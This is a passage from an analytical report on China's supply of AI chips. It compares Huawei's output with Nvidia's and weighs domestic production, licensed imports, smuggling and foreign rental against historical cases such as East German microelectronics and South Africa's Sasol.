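Chip exports looked profitable within the bloc. The Politburo paper says every 100 marks' worth of integrated circuits exported to other socialist countries earned about 202 marks. Its author, the economic chief Günter Mittag, used such figures to argue against a proposal by Gerhard Schürer, the head of state planning, to stop building new component factories.

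In October 1989, days before the Berlin Wall fell, Schürer, Beil and colleagues gave the Politburo a much bleaker account in *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen* (1989). They wrote that East German microelectronics cost several times the international level and needed more than three billion marks a year in support. They added that concentrating investment on a few favoured industries had left others behind, including suppliers of parts. A chip programme needs those suppliers, so favouring the most visible factories can slow the whole effort. China could make a similar mistake if it built logic factories faster than it expanded HBM production.

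Historians disagree about why the programme failed. Many blame central planning, which discouraged companies from taking risks. The historian Olaf Klenke argues that planning had worked well enough in earlier decades, and that the bigger problem was East Germany's exclusion from a world economy in which companies shared suppliers and spread development costs over huge markets. Another argument is that East German factories had too little pressure to improve because the Soviet Union was willing to buy outdated machines.

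China is stronger on most of these points. It has a huge home market, many competing chip designers and a large stock of foreign scanners. But Klenke's explanation still partly applies, because export controls cut China's chipmakers off from the best suppliers, while TSMC and Nvidia can use all of them.

### How well the cases fit AI chips

The table gives short answers to the five questions. The last two rows separate a basic domestic supply of AI chips, such as one million H100-equivalents a year, from an attempt to match Nvidia.

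| Case | Quantity needed | Could more equipment make up for crude equipment? | Could the state import what it lacked? | Did the process improve? | Was the rival product improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge uranium | Fixed | Yes | Little need | A better method replaced it | No |
| German fuel | Grew with the war | Yes | Before the war | Yes, mostly early on | Not much |
| Sasol | Grew with the economy | Yes | Yes, including crude oil | Yes, after about five years | Not much |
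| East German and Soviet chips | Growing | Partly | Partly, by smuggling | Yes, but too slowly | Yes, quickly |
| AI chips for a basic supply | Roughly fixed at first | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, but it matters less |
| AI chips to match Nvidia | Growing quickly | Only with vastly more wafers and memory | Partly | Yes | Yes, quickly |

As with calutrons, a state can add up the output of many weak chips. Four 256-kilobit memory chips store as much as one one-megabit chip, and two Ascend 950DTs have about the rated speed of one H100. But a bomb project succeeds once it has a certain amount of uranium, while a country that wants the world's best AI has to match whatever its competitors build next.

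A single training run is the closest AI equivalent to the bomb. It needs a fixed number of chips, and China could fill even a site the size of Colossus 2 within months if other customers waited. That would be enough for one model with a particular ability, but if the government wanted the leading model, it would soon have to build a bigger site.

Sasol is a better guide to the modest version of the brute-force argument, in which China makes enough chips for important domestic work. South Africa needed only enough fuel to make an embargo less dangerous, and motorists could not tell whether their petrol came from coal. Similarly, a Chinese hospital or ministry may not care that its AI service runs on two Ascends instead of one H100, as long as the service works.

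This comparison becomes weaker if users come to need models too demanding for the available chips. An old car runs on the same petrol each year, but newer AI models may need much more computing power. East Germany's machine tools had this problem. Buyers in the protected markets at home and in the Soviet bloc would have taken them anyway, but Western customers compared them with the latest products. Foreign customers will judge Chinese AI companies' products the same way, even if the Chinese government is satisfied with less.

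### Why famous precedents can mislead

People who think money can solve the problem tend to cite the atomic bomb, and sceptics tend to cite Soviet chips. Both are famous because their results were dramatic, so they are weak evidence of how often this kind of programme works, and a success rate can't be estimated from five selected cases.

Failed projects are also easier to forget, and few people cite the following two in arguments about what a determined state can do. In the 1950s East Germany built up an aircraft industry that employed 25,000 people and became its most expensive industrial project. The government closed it in 1961, after a prototype flight had ended in disaster and the Soviet Union, the customer it depended on, no longer needed the planes. The 1988 Politburo paper mentions an uneconomic factory, approved by the government in 1973, that made yeast for animal feed, and asks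 planners to work out what resources closing it would free up.

The date of the assessment matters too. In 1960 South African officials were calling Sasol uneconomic and ruled out closing it only for political reasons. Twenty years later South Africa was building two giant plants. A judgement on China's chip programme in 2026, whether favourable or unfavourable, could look just as wrong by 2040.

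None of the longer programmes relied on domestic production alone. In 1941 Romania supplied Germany and its allies with 5.5 million tons of crude oil, more than all of Germany's synthetic output. South Africa kept buying oil through multinational companies and less reputable traders while Sasol made about a third of the country's petrol, and East Germany smuggled in Western equipment to make its chips. Uneconomic production at home was often not the cheapest way for these states to increase supply.

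## Making chips at home compared with importing, smuggling or renting

China gets more computing power from foreign technology than from chips it makes entirely at home. Huawei's 2026 output includes about 500,000 H100-equivalents with both Chinese logic dies and Chinese memory. Early in the year, Chinese companies were probably renting about twice that much computing power in foreign data centres. Most foreign sources are cheaper or faster than building factories, but other governments can cut them off, and in November 2026 the United States acted against the largest source. Beijing has also turned away Nvidia chips that Washington had approved, giving up computing power now to protect the market for Chinese chips.

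### What each route supplied

The table gives estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets where they exist.

| Route | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips with Chinese dies and memory | Little | 500,000 |
| Huawei chips with foreign dies or memory | Up to 640,000 | 380,000 |
| Licensed Nvidia chips | About 50,000 | 60,000–100,000 sold by late October |
| Smuggled accelerators | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | No comparable estimate |
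| Rented foreign capacity | No yearly estimate | 1.03 million in use early in the year (600,000–1.8 million) |

The Huawei rows use Epoch AI's chip counts. The 2025 figure is an upper limit because it treats all 800,000 accelerators as 910Cs, though some were slower 910Bs. ChinaTalk estimated the smuggled and rented amounts by simulation, drawing each unknown from a plausible range 200,000 times to see how much the totals varied. The rented row isn't directly comparable with the others because a company can use a rented chip only until the contract ends, while a chip it buys works for years.

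Most of Huawei's 2025 accelerators used dies from TSMC, so those with SMIC dies came to less than 320,000 H100-equivalents. Smugglers may therefore have supplied as much computing power that year as SMIC did through Huawei. ChinaTalk counts about 204,000 H100-equivalents from all other Chinese designers over several years, compared with 700,000 from Huawei.

ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, counting chips from every route and every year, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing that Chinese AI companies need, also reached 2.8 million. It found a minimum of 558,000, then reached the higher figure by assuming that the whole fleet is busy 20% of the time. Assuming 40% would give 1.4 million, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks.

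### TSMC's dies and foreign memory

TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei through intermediaries in 2023 and 2024. An earlier press report put the number at two million. If Huawei used all the dies in 910Cs and 80% of the packages worked, they would provide about 930,000 H100-equivalents, or 640,000 using the earlier count. The higher figure is slightly more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

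At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed about 181,000 wafers to make 2.9 million dies itself. That is nine months of China's entire advanced output at Nikkei Asia's upper limit of 20,000 wafers a month.

Huawei also relies on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects it to make 510,000 accelerators in 2026 with memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. These accelerators would use about 4.7 million stacks, assuming eight for each 910C, four for each 950DT and the same packaging losses. The foreign dies and memory have given Huawei time, as have the scanners China bought before the controls tightened. But the stockpiles of dies and memory won't last, so Huawei can't plan future production around them.

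### Licensed imports

For more than a year, the H20 was the chip Nvidia could legally sell to China. It had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, equivalent to 224,000 H100s. If sales were steady, about 50,000 of those H100-equivalents arrived in 2025. These figures understate the H20's value for running trained models, where ChinaTalk thinks it may be better than an H100.

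In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory. BIS began reviewing applications case by case on 13 January 2026 (BIS, 2026). Exporters had to show that a sale would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers. China could buy at most half as many chips as Nvidia sold in the United States, and the American government would take up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

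By 11 May 2026, officials had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approved chips would roughly equal Huawei's output for the year, and the full request would have been nearly four times that output.

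In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips.

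*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, gives a much larger number. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because if those chips made up the quarter's licensed sales, Nvidia would have charged only about $4,000 for each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as licensed sales to China, or the sources' figure was too high.

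On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason. Three days later Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped despite the approvals, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. According to these latest statements, licensed H200 sales remain legal under American rules, but Nvidia isn't shipping the chips and Beijing isn't admitting them in bulk.

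Legal imports of weaker chips may matter more. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If each card had the H20's rated speed, three million would add 450,000 H100-equivalents, about half of Huawei's 2026 output. An order of that size could take a long time to fill, and a change in American policy could stop it.

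### Smuggled accelerators

Smuggling probably doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 140,000 chips to 312,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk takes the 2024 figure from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, whose 90% range runs from 17,500 to 780,000 chips. Part of the increase comes from faster chips, since one Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

A single case can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 until news broke of an alleged plot by executives at Supermicro, an American server maker, to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of chips entered China in one quarter of 2025, which allows a rough check. If that rate held all year and the chips were all B200s at $50,000 each, China would have received 80,000 chips, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, which is within ChinaTalk's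 range.

Prices suggest that supply has not kept up with demand in 2026. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Demand rose quickly, so prices could have climbed even if smuggling grew.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

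US enforcement against chip smuggling has been slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a dispute with Beijing. A government that wants a trade truce has a reason to enforce its export controls less strictly.

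### Renting abroad

Until November 2026, American controls mostly restricted where chips were located rather than who used them over the internet, so Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia or the United States without importing any. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. ChinaTalk's figures imply an addition of about 56%, though the largest single unknown in them is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

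Chinese companies could probably use this capacity for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, so a company can train a model at a single foreign site and send home only the result. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who says the training may have happened outside China.

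Since 19 November, the new American rule has required companies to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure McGuire used. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit for all Chinese customers at one site or a group of linked sites is roughly 750 H100s, which is far too few to train a leading model.

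Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule threatens their supply of new chips, so operators that expect to keep buying from Nvidia have a strong reason to comply, though others may keep their Chinese customers for a while. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, thinks some of the rule's claims about earlier deals are contestable.

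Renting could have grown much larger without the new restrictions. The investment bank Jefferies expects them to cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data centre revenue next year. If all of that revenue came from Blackwell chips at $40,000 each, the lost sales would equal 2.8 to 3.9 million H100-equivalents, over three times Huawei's 2026 output. The true number is lower, because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and the restrictions also require licences for many customers in Southeast Asia and Brazil who have no link to China.

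### Cost, speed and control

The table compares the routes from the point of view of a government that only wants computing power.

| Route | Cost per H100-equivalent | Speed | Scale | How a foreign government can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | $24,000 | Eight months from wafer to chip, years for a new factory | Limited by SMIC's wafers | Slowly, by cutting off equipment and servicing |
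| Ascend 950DT | $40,000–75,000 | The same | Limited by HBM | The same, plus controls on foreign HBM |
| Licensed H200 | $30,000–65,000 | Months of licensing, then fast | Up to millions if both governments agree | At once, for future deliveries |
| Smuggled H200 | About $110,000 | Uncertain | Hundreds of thousands a year | Only partly, through investigations |
| Rented H100 | About $22,000 a year | Immediate where capacity exists | About a million now | Quickly, through the data centre's owner |

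The upper price for a licensed H200 is the 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) per card that a university paid, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The smuggled price is an eighth of the asking price for a complete server, and the rent assumes an illustrative $2.50 an hour. Smuggled Blackwells cost even more, with sellers asking over 20 million yuan per server, or about $150,000 per H100-equivalent if each server holds eight B200s.

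Chinese-made chips seem reasonably priced compared with the other chips sold in China. They are expensive compared with what an American company pays for Nvidia's B300, about $16,000 per H100-equivalent, but few Chinese buyers can get that price. Some pay $110,000 for a smuggled H200, so they evidently value its software and memory far more than its rated speed.

The routes also differ in what happens after a cut-off. A Chinese company that owns an H200 keeps it when sales stop, although Nvidia won't repair a smuggled one. A company that rents can lose access to the chips overnight. Domestic production is the hardest route to stop from outside, and the only one that leaves China able to make more chips.

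### Why Beijing turns chips away

In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News, says that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

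This policy gives some idea of how much computing power Beijing will give up for independence. If Beijing admits only 200,000 of the 880,000 approved chips, it gives up as many as 680,000 H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of Huawei's 2026 output. Replacing them with Ascend 950s would take 68,000 wafers, more than three months of China's total advanced production at 20,000 wafers a month.

Choosing domestic chips over imports costs little extra money. An H200 at $30,000 plus a 25% charge comes to $37,500, close to the $40,000 for two 950DTs at Epoch AI's assumed price. Beijing mostly gives up computing power that its companies could have used this year.

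Beijing accepts less computing power overall in exchange for guaranteed customers for Huawei, but it hasn't been willing to leave its best AI laboratories short of chips. Officials have allowed in some H200s for training, where Huawei's Ascend chips are weakest, and have protected the market for inference, where DeepSeek already uses Ascends to serve customers. Chinese companies have also kept renting computing power abroad and ordering weaker Nvidia cards. Beijing may have been bargaining for better chips, in which case its refusals are weaker evidence that it wants independence.

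Nvidia's decision to stop shipping in November suggests Beijing was right to be cautious. A Chinese company that had planned its data centres around H200s would have lost its supplier within a year of Trump's announcement.

### Does selling chips slow Chinese production?

Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China argue that every sale takes business from Huawei, which leaves Huawei with less money to invest and keeps Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Opponents reply that China will make as many chips as it can anyway, so imports add to its total.

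For now, the evidence favours the opponents of selling H200s to China. Imports can only displace chips that China could otherwise have made and sold, and Huawei already can't meet demand. H200s also use TSMC's wafers and foreign memory, so importing them doesn't use any of SMIC's or CXMT's capacity. Under these conditions, another 100,000 H200s would give China close to 100,000 more H100-equivalents.

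Sales of the H20 support the same conclusion. Chinese companies bought nearly 1.5 million of them while Huawei was expanding production, and Huawei still made 800,000 accelerators in 2025. Huawei might have grown faster without the competition, but its reliance on TSMC's dies and foreign memory suggests that a shortage of components limited it more than a lack of customers did.

Chip sales to China could slow Chinese production if they were large enough to satisfy demand for several years. Had Washington approved all 3.4 million chips and Beijing let them in, Huawei might have had to cut its prices, and developers would have had less reason to rewrite their software for Ascends. Beijing's restrictions suggest that its officials take this possibility seriously, but they also make such a slowdown unlikely, because Beijing can let in enough chips to help its laboratories without letting in enough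 to hurt Huawei.

The case for selling also relied on a generous view of Huawei. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a report that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as good as Nvidia's similar NVL72 system. But as McGuire argued, Huawei can build too few of these systems to rival Nvidia's supply.

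## Whether the gap with the United States widens or holds

Nvidia will make about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates. That ratio will probably rise by 2028, because Huawei is using up its stock of foreign memory chips. It could return to about its present level by 2030, but only if Chinese memory makers expand very quickly. The absolute difference in computing power grows in every case, and Huawei's chips stay about four years behind Nvidia's.

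### Ratio, difference and years behind

People use "the gap" for three quantities:

- the ratio, which is the leader's yearly output divided by the follower's;
- the absolute difference, which is the leader's output minus the follower's;
- the lag, which is how many years ago the leader was making what the follower makes now.

Suppose the leader's output grows by a factor of g each year and the follower is always L years behind. Then:

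ratio = g^L

absolute difference = leader's output × (1 − 1 ÷ g^L)

If g and L stay constant, the ratio does too, but the absolute difference grows as fast as the leader's output. The table shows a leader that doubles its output every year and a follower four years behind.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 15 |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 60 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 16 | 240 |

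From these figures, one analyst could say that the gap has held steady and another that it has grown 16-fold.

The ratio can also rise while the lag stays the same, if the leader speeds up. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but it expects the ratio between their best chips to rise from about 7 to 17.5 by 2027. With a four-year lag, a ratio of 7 means the leader's chips improved 1.6-fold a year, and a ratio of 17.5 means they improved twofold a year.

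The 17.5 ratio compares Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei has since brought forward the launch of its next chip. It plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960 would be twice as fast as the 950, which would lower the ratio to about nine.

A launch date is weak evidence of supply, though. Eric Xu of Huawei said in September 2026 that the 950DT systems were still in testing and would ship in volume around the end of the year (母, 2026, *华为开创AI时代计算架构*). The 960DT would therefore launch about when its predecessor became widely available. Somala and Bye (2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*) accounted for the faster roadmap and still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind in chip performance and total output.

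### Total output to 2030

The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of total computing power, in millions of H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia's output grows about 2.1-fold a year between 2026 and 2028. The lag is how long it would take to grow from Huawei's level to Nvidia's at that rate. The 2030 figure for Nvidia extends the same growth rate for two more years.

| Year and memory counted | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio | Difference | Lag in years |
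|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory | 0.88 | 23 | 26 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 0.12 | 23 | about 190 | 23 | 7.2 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 | nearly 100 | about 100 | 99 | 6.3 |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 | 435 | 24–36 | about 420 | 4.3–4.9 |

The estimates of 0.88 million for 2026 and one million for 2028 are not directly comparable. The 2026 figure includes chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and the 950PR, which has slower memory, while the 2028 figure excludes both. On Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output grows about eightfold in two years and the ratio roughly halves.

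Huawei's actual ratio depends on how much other memory it can find. If the 960PR uses slower memory, as the 950PR does, Huawei's total for 2028 will exceed one million. Smuggling could also raise the total. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei would then make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

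In the optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's output would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.1 a year from 2026, about as fast as Nvidia's, so the ratio between the two in 2030 would be close to the 2026 ratio. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030.

These estimates are uncertain because Nvidia might also run short of memory and Epoch AI's range for the speed of its 2028 chip is wide. But the ratio on Chinese HBM stays above 20 through 2028 even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

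### How dense SMIC's chips can get

Huawei's chips lag partly because SMIC can't pack transistors as tightly as TSMC. Designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks of transistors arranged in rows. A cell's area depends on its height and the gate pitch, the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates. STEEL Team and colleagues used both dimensions to project how small SMIC could make its cells without EUV.

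| SMIC process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+3, in production | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113 |
| N+4, projected | 198 nm | 54 nm | 138 |
| N+5, projected | 170 nm | 53 nm | 164 |

To reach N+4, SMIC would have to run four wires through each cell on the lowest metal level instead of five, and put the two types of transistor closer together. It would also need quadruple patterning on more metal levels. STEEL Team and colleagues think each change is plausible, but that making all of them at once would be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3.

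N+5 would need a different approach, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. This would leave more room for signals on the front and even let SMIC relax the tightest metal pitch slightly, but SMIC would have to thin each wafer and align new patterns from behind. After that, SMIC could shrink its transistors little further, because about 48 nm has been the practical limit for gate pitch even with EUV.

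TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, already fits about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. N+5 would reach less than three-quarters of that. TSMC's next major process for Nvidia, A16, should exceed 250 million. It should go into the Feynman chips in 2028, when Epoch AI expects Huawei to move to N+4. TSMC would then keep a density advantage of roughly two to one.

Huawei nevertheless wants its chips to become seven times as fast over two generations, according to Somala and Bye. A 20% gain in density leaves a factor of nearly six that must come from elsewhere. Some of it will come from larger packages with more silicon, which use more wafers. Some will come from circuits designed for low-precision arithmetic, which do more calculations with the same silicon. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that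 the 960PR's 4-bit speed is double what Huawei had led people to expect. Such gains help models that tolerate 4-bit numbers, but H100-equivalents based on 8-bit arithmetic don't include them.

### Stacking logic with LogicFolding

LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking logic, joins two dies face to face through tiny copper pads, a technique called hybrid bonding. Designers split each block of the chip, such as a processor core, between the two dies. A signal that would have needed a long wire across one die can then take a short vertical path, which saves time and energy.

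The first product is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei launched in its Mate 90 series in October 2026. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) describes an upper die, made on N+3, that does most of the computing and a lower die, made on N+2, that holds the caches and external connections. About 80,000 vertical connections link the chip to the material beneath it, and the space around them takes up 8% of the lower die's usable area. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) also describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits. The chip therefore only partly tests stacking logic on logic.

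Huawei says transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) puts each die at about 121 mm². Huawei's density figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. When the area of both layers is counted, the density is 119 million per square millimetre, 23% less than in the previous chip. LogicFolding can make a package faster, but it doesn't reduce how many wafers are needed to make a given number of transistors.

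Heat is a concern with stacked chips, but He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, argues that moving signals through wires uses more power than engineers had assumed, so shorter wires can make a denser chip run cooler (Zhou, 2026, *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed*). According to *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026), Huawei reports that power fell by 66% in the chip's AI processor, 58% in its graphics processor and 41% in its fastest general-purpose cores.

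Huawei measured the 41% power reduction with the new core running at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts, and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. Power rises with clock speed and with the square of the voltage, so those settings alone would cut it by about 39%. Folding helps by letting the new core do the same work at the lower settings. Huawei also reports a 13% higher peak clock speed, but only at 1.1 volts, so a buyer can't have both gains at once.

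Yield is a harder problem for AI chips than for phones. If a factory bonds whole wafers together, it can't discard bad dies first, and both dies in each stack have to work. Epoch AI extends its example of a phone die with a 70% yield to stacks:

| Die in each layer | Yield of one die | Yield of a two-die stack |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
| Ascend 950 logic die, 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
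| Near the largest a scanner can print, 800 mm² | 12% | about 1% |

The middle row uses the same defect density, and no row includes bonding failures. Huawei could improve these results by testing dies and bonding only the good ones, but it would have to place each die individually with great precision. A stacked AI chip is also much harder to cool and supply with power than a stacked phone processor, because it uses hundreds of watts rather than perhaps 10.

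Huawei plans to practise LogicFolding on phone chips before using it in an Ascend chip in 2030. American export controls exclude most bonding machines but cover some tools for making the vertical connections, which become more important with three or more layers.

Huawei's competitors can stack chips too. Nvidia's Feynman will reportedly have two layers of A16 logic in 2028, with a combined density of more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. That would be nearly four times the density of an unstacked Ascend on N+4. STEEL Team and colleagues applied Huawei's way of counting to AMD's MI450X, a stacked AI chip from 2026, and got 460 million. On the same basis, they put Huawei's target for 2031 at 295 million. LogicFolding may keep Huawei from falling further behind, but it will help Huawei catch up only if Huawei learns to stack better than companies that start with denser layers.

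### Memory speed and larger systems

Huawei is further behind Nvidia in peak arithmetic speed than in some other measures. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its chips for 2026 have 1.4% of the total memory speed of Nvidia's, rising to 3.2% in 2028, when the figure for arithmetic speed is about 1%. Huawei is therefore gaining on Nvidia in relative terms for generating text, which depends heavily on memory speed, although the absolute difference in memory speed roughly quadruples.

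Huawei's large systems could also make up for some of the performance its individual chips lack. The table lists the number of chips in each system's fastest network and how much data each chip can send into it.

| System | Chips | Terabytes a second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72, Blackwell | 72 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia NVL72, Rubin | 72 | 1.8 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 |

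In Nvidia's racks, all the chips can send data to each other at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build such a network for 8,192 chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the whole system. Traffic between distant chips shares links that may be congested. Xu argues that Nvidia has the worse problem once data leaves the rack. According to 母, he puts the speed between racks at up to 800 gigabytes a second for Huawei and 200 for Nvidia.

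Huawei's design suits models that consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip less to store and compute. The messages between chips are tiny, so how quickly a chip can send each one matters more than how much data the link can carry. However, Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well its network performs under heavy load.

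Huawei (2026) says it is already deploying a cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950 cards. Each card has half the rated speed of an H100, so the cluster's rated speed equals that of 128,000 H100s, about a ninth of Colossus 2's. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, said the cluster's size reflects the memory needed to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters and the power that a single Chinese data centre site can draw from the grid.

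Better software would also help. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* cites reports that the 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance when running models, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's. If that shortfall applied to all of Huawei's chips, the ratio in 2026 would be about 35 instead of 26. Software as good as Nvidia's would only bring it back down to 26.

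Huawei's Ascend chips have been particularly weak at training. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on them, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to Epoch AI. Xu now says that the 950DT has performed very well in training tests and expects developers to train many models on it from 2027. Wider use would create more chances to find and fix faults, and Chinese laboratories have a strong incentive to do so because they are short of chips. Huawei has a product to sell, so a leading model trained entirely on Ascend chips would be much better evidence than Xu's forecast.

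### Other designers and a Chinese EUV machine

A comparison of Huawei and Nvidia leaves out other companies in both countries, but including them hardly changes the ratio. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei provides about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, so adding Cambricon and the rest would raise the Chinese total for 2026 from 0.88 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. McGuire estimated that Google's chips added about a third to Nvidia's output in 2025. If that still holds in 2026, the American total is about 31 million, or 28 times the Chinese total.

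China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes large linked systems from Sugon and Lenovo as well as Huawei. More designers may produce better ideas, but they can't increase the country's output much while they compete for the same wafers and memory.

A working Chinese EUV machine would matter more in the long run, because it would lift the limit on density, but Epoch AI doesn't expect one to be ready for production until after 2030. Huawei's targets may already rely on one. STEEL Team and colleagues think the sharp rise in density that Huawei plans for 2031 implies a third layer of logic, some use of EUV, or very aggressive DUV patterning.

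### Which measure matters for which use

The ratio and the lag matter most for training the most advanced models, because a laboratory competes with whatever its rivals can train at the same time. But a government can concentrate its chips, as McGuire accepted, so the largest clusters should be compared. If China put all of Huawei's projected one million H100-equivalents for 2028 into one site, that site would be about as large as Colossus 2 was in 2026, a lag of only two years. The largest American site would by then be about 11 times as large, if the size of the largest cluster kept doubling every seven months.

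Concentrating the chips like this would leave none for anyone else. Liao expects China to have six or seven frontier laboratories within two years. If seven laboratories split the chips equally, each would get about 140,000 H100-equivalents.

For running models, the size of China's domestic supply matters more than its ratio to American supply, as with South Africa's fuel from coal. The ratio becomes important when Chinese companies compete for foreign customers, or when users want large numbers of AI agents working at once. Xu said Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad and had supplied only very small quantities to a few countries.

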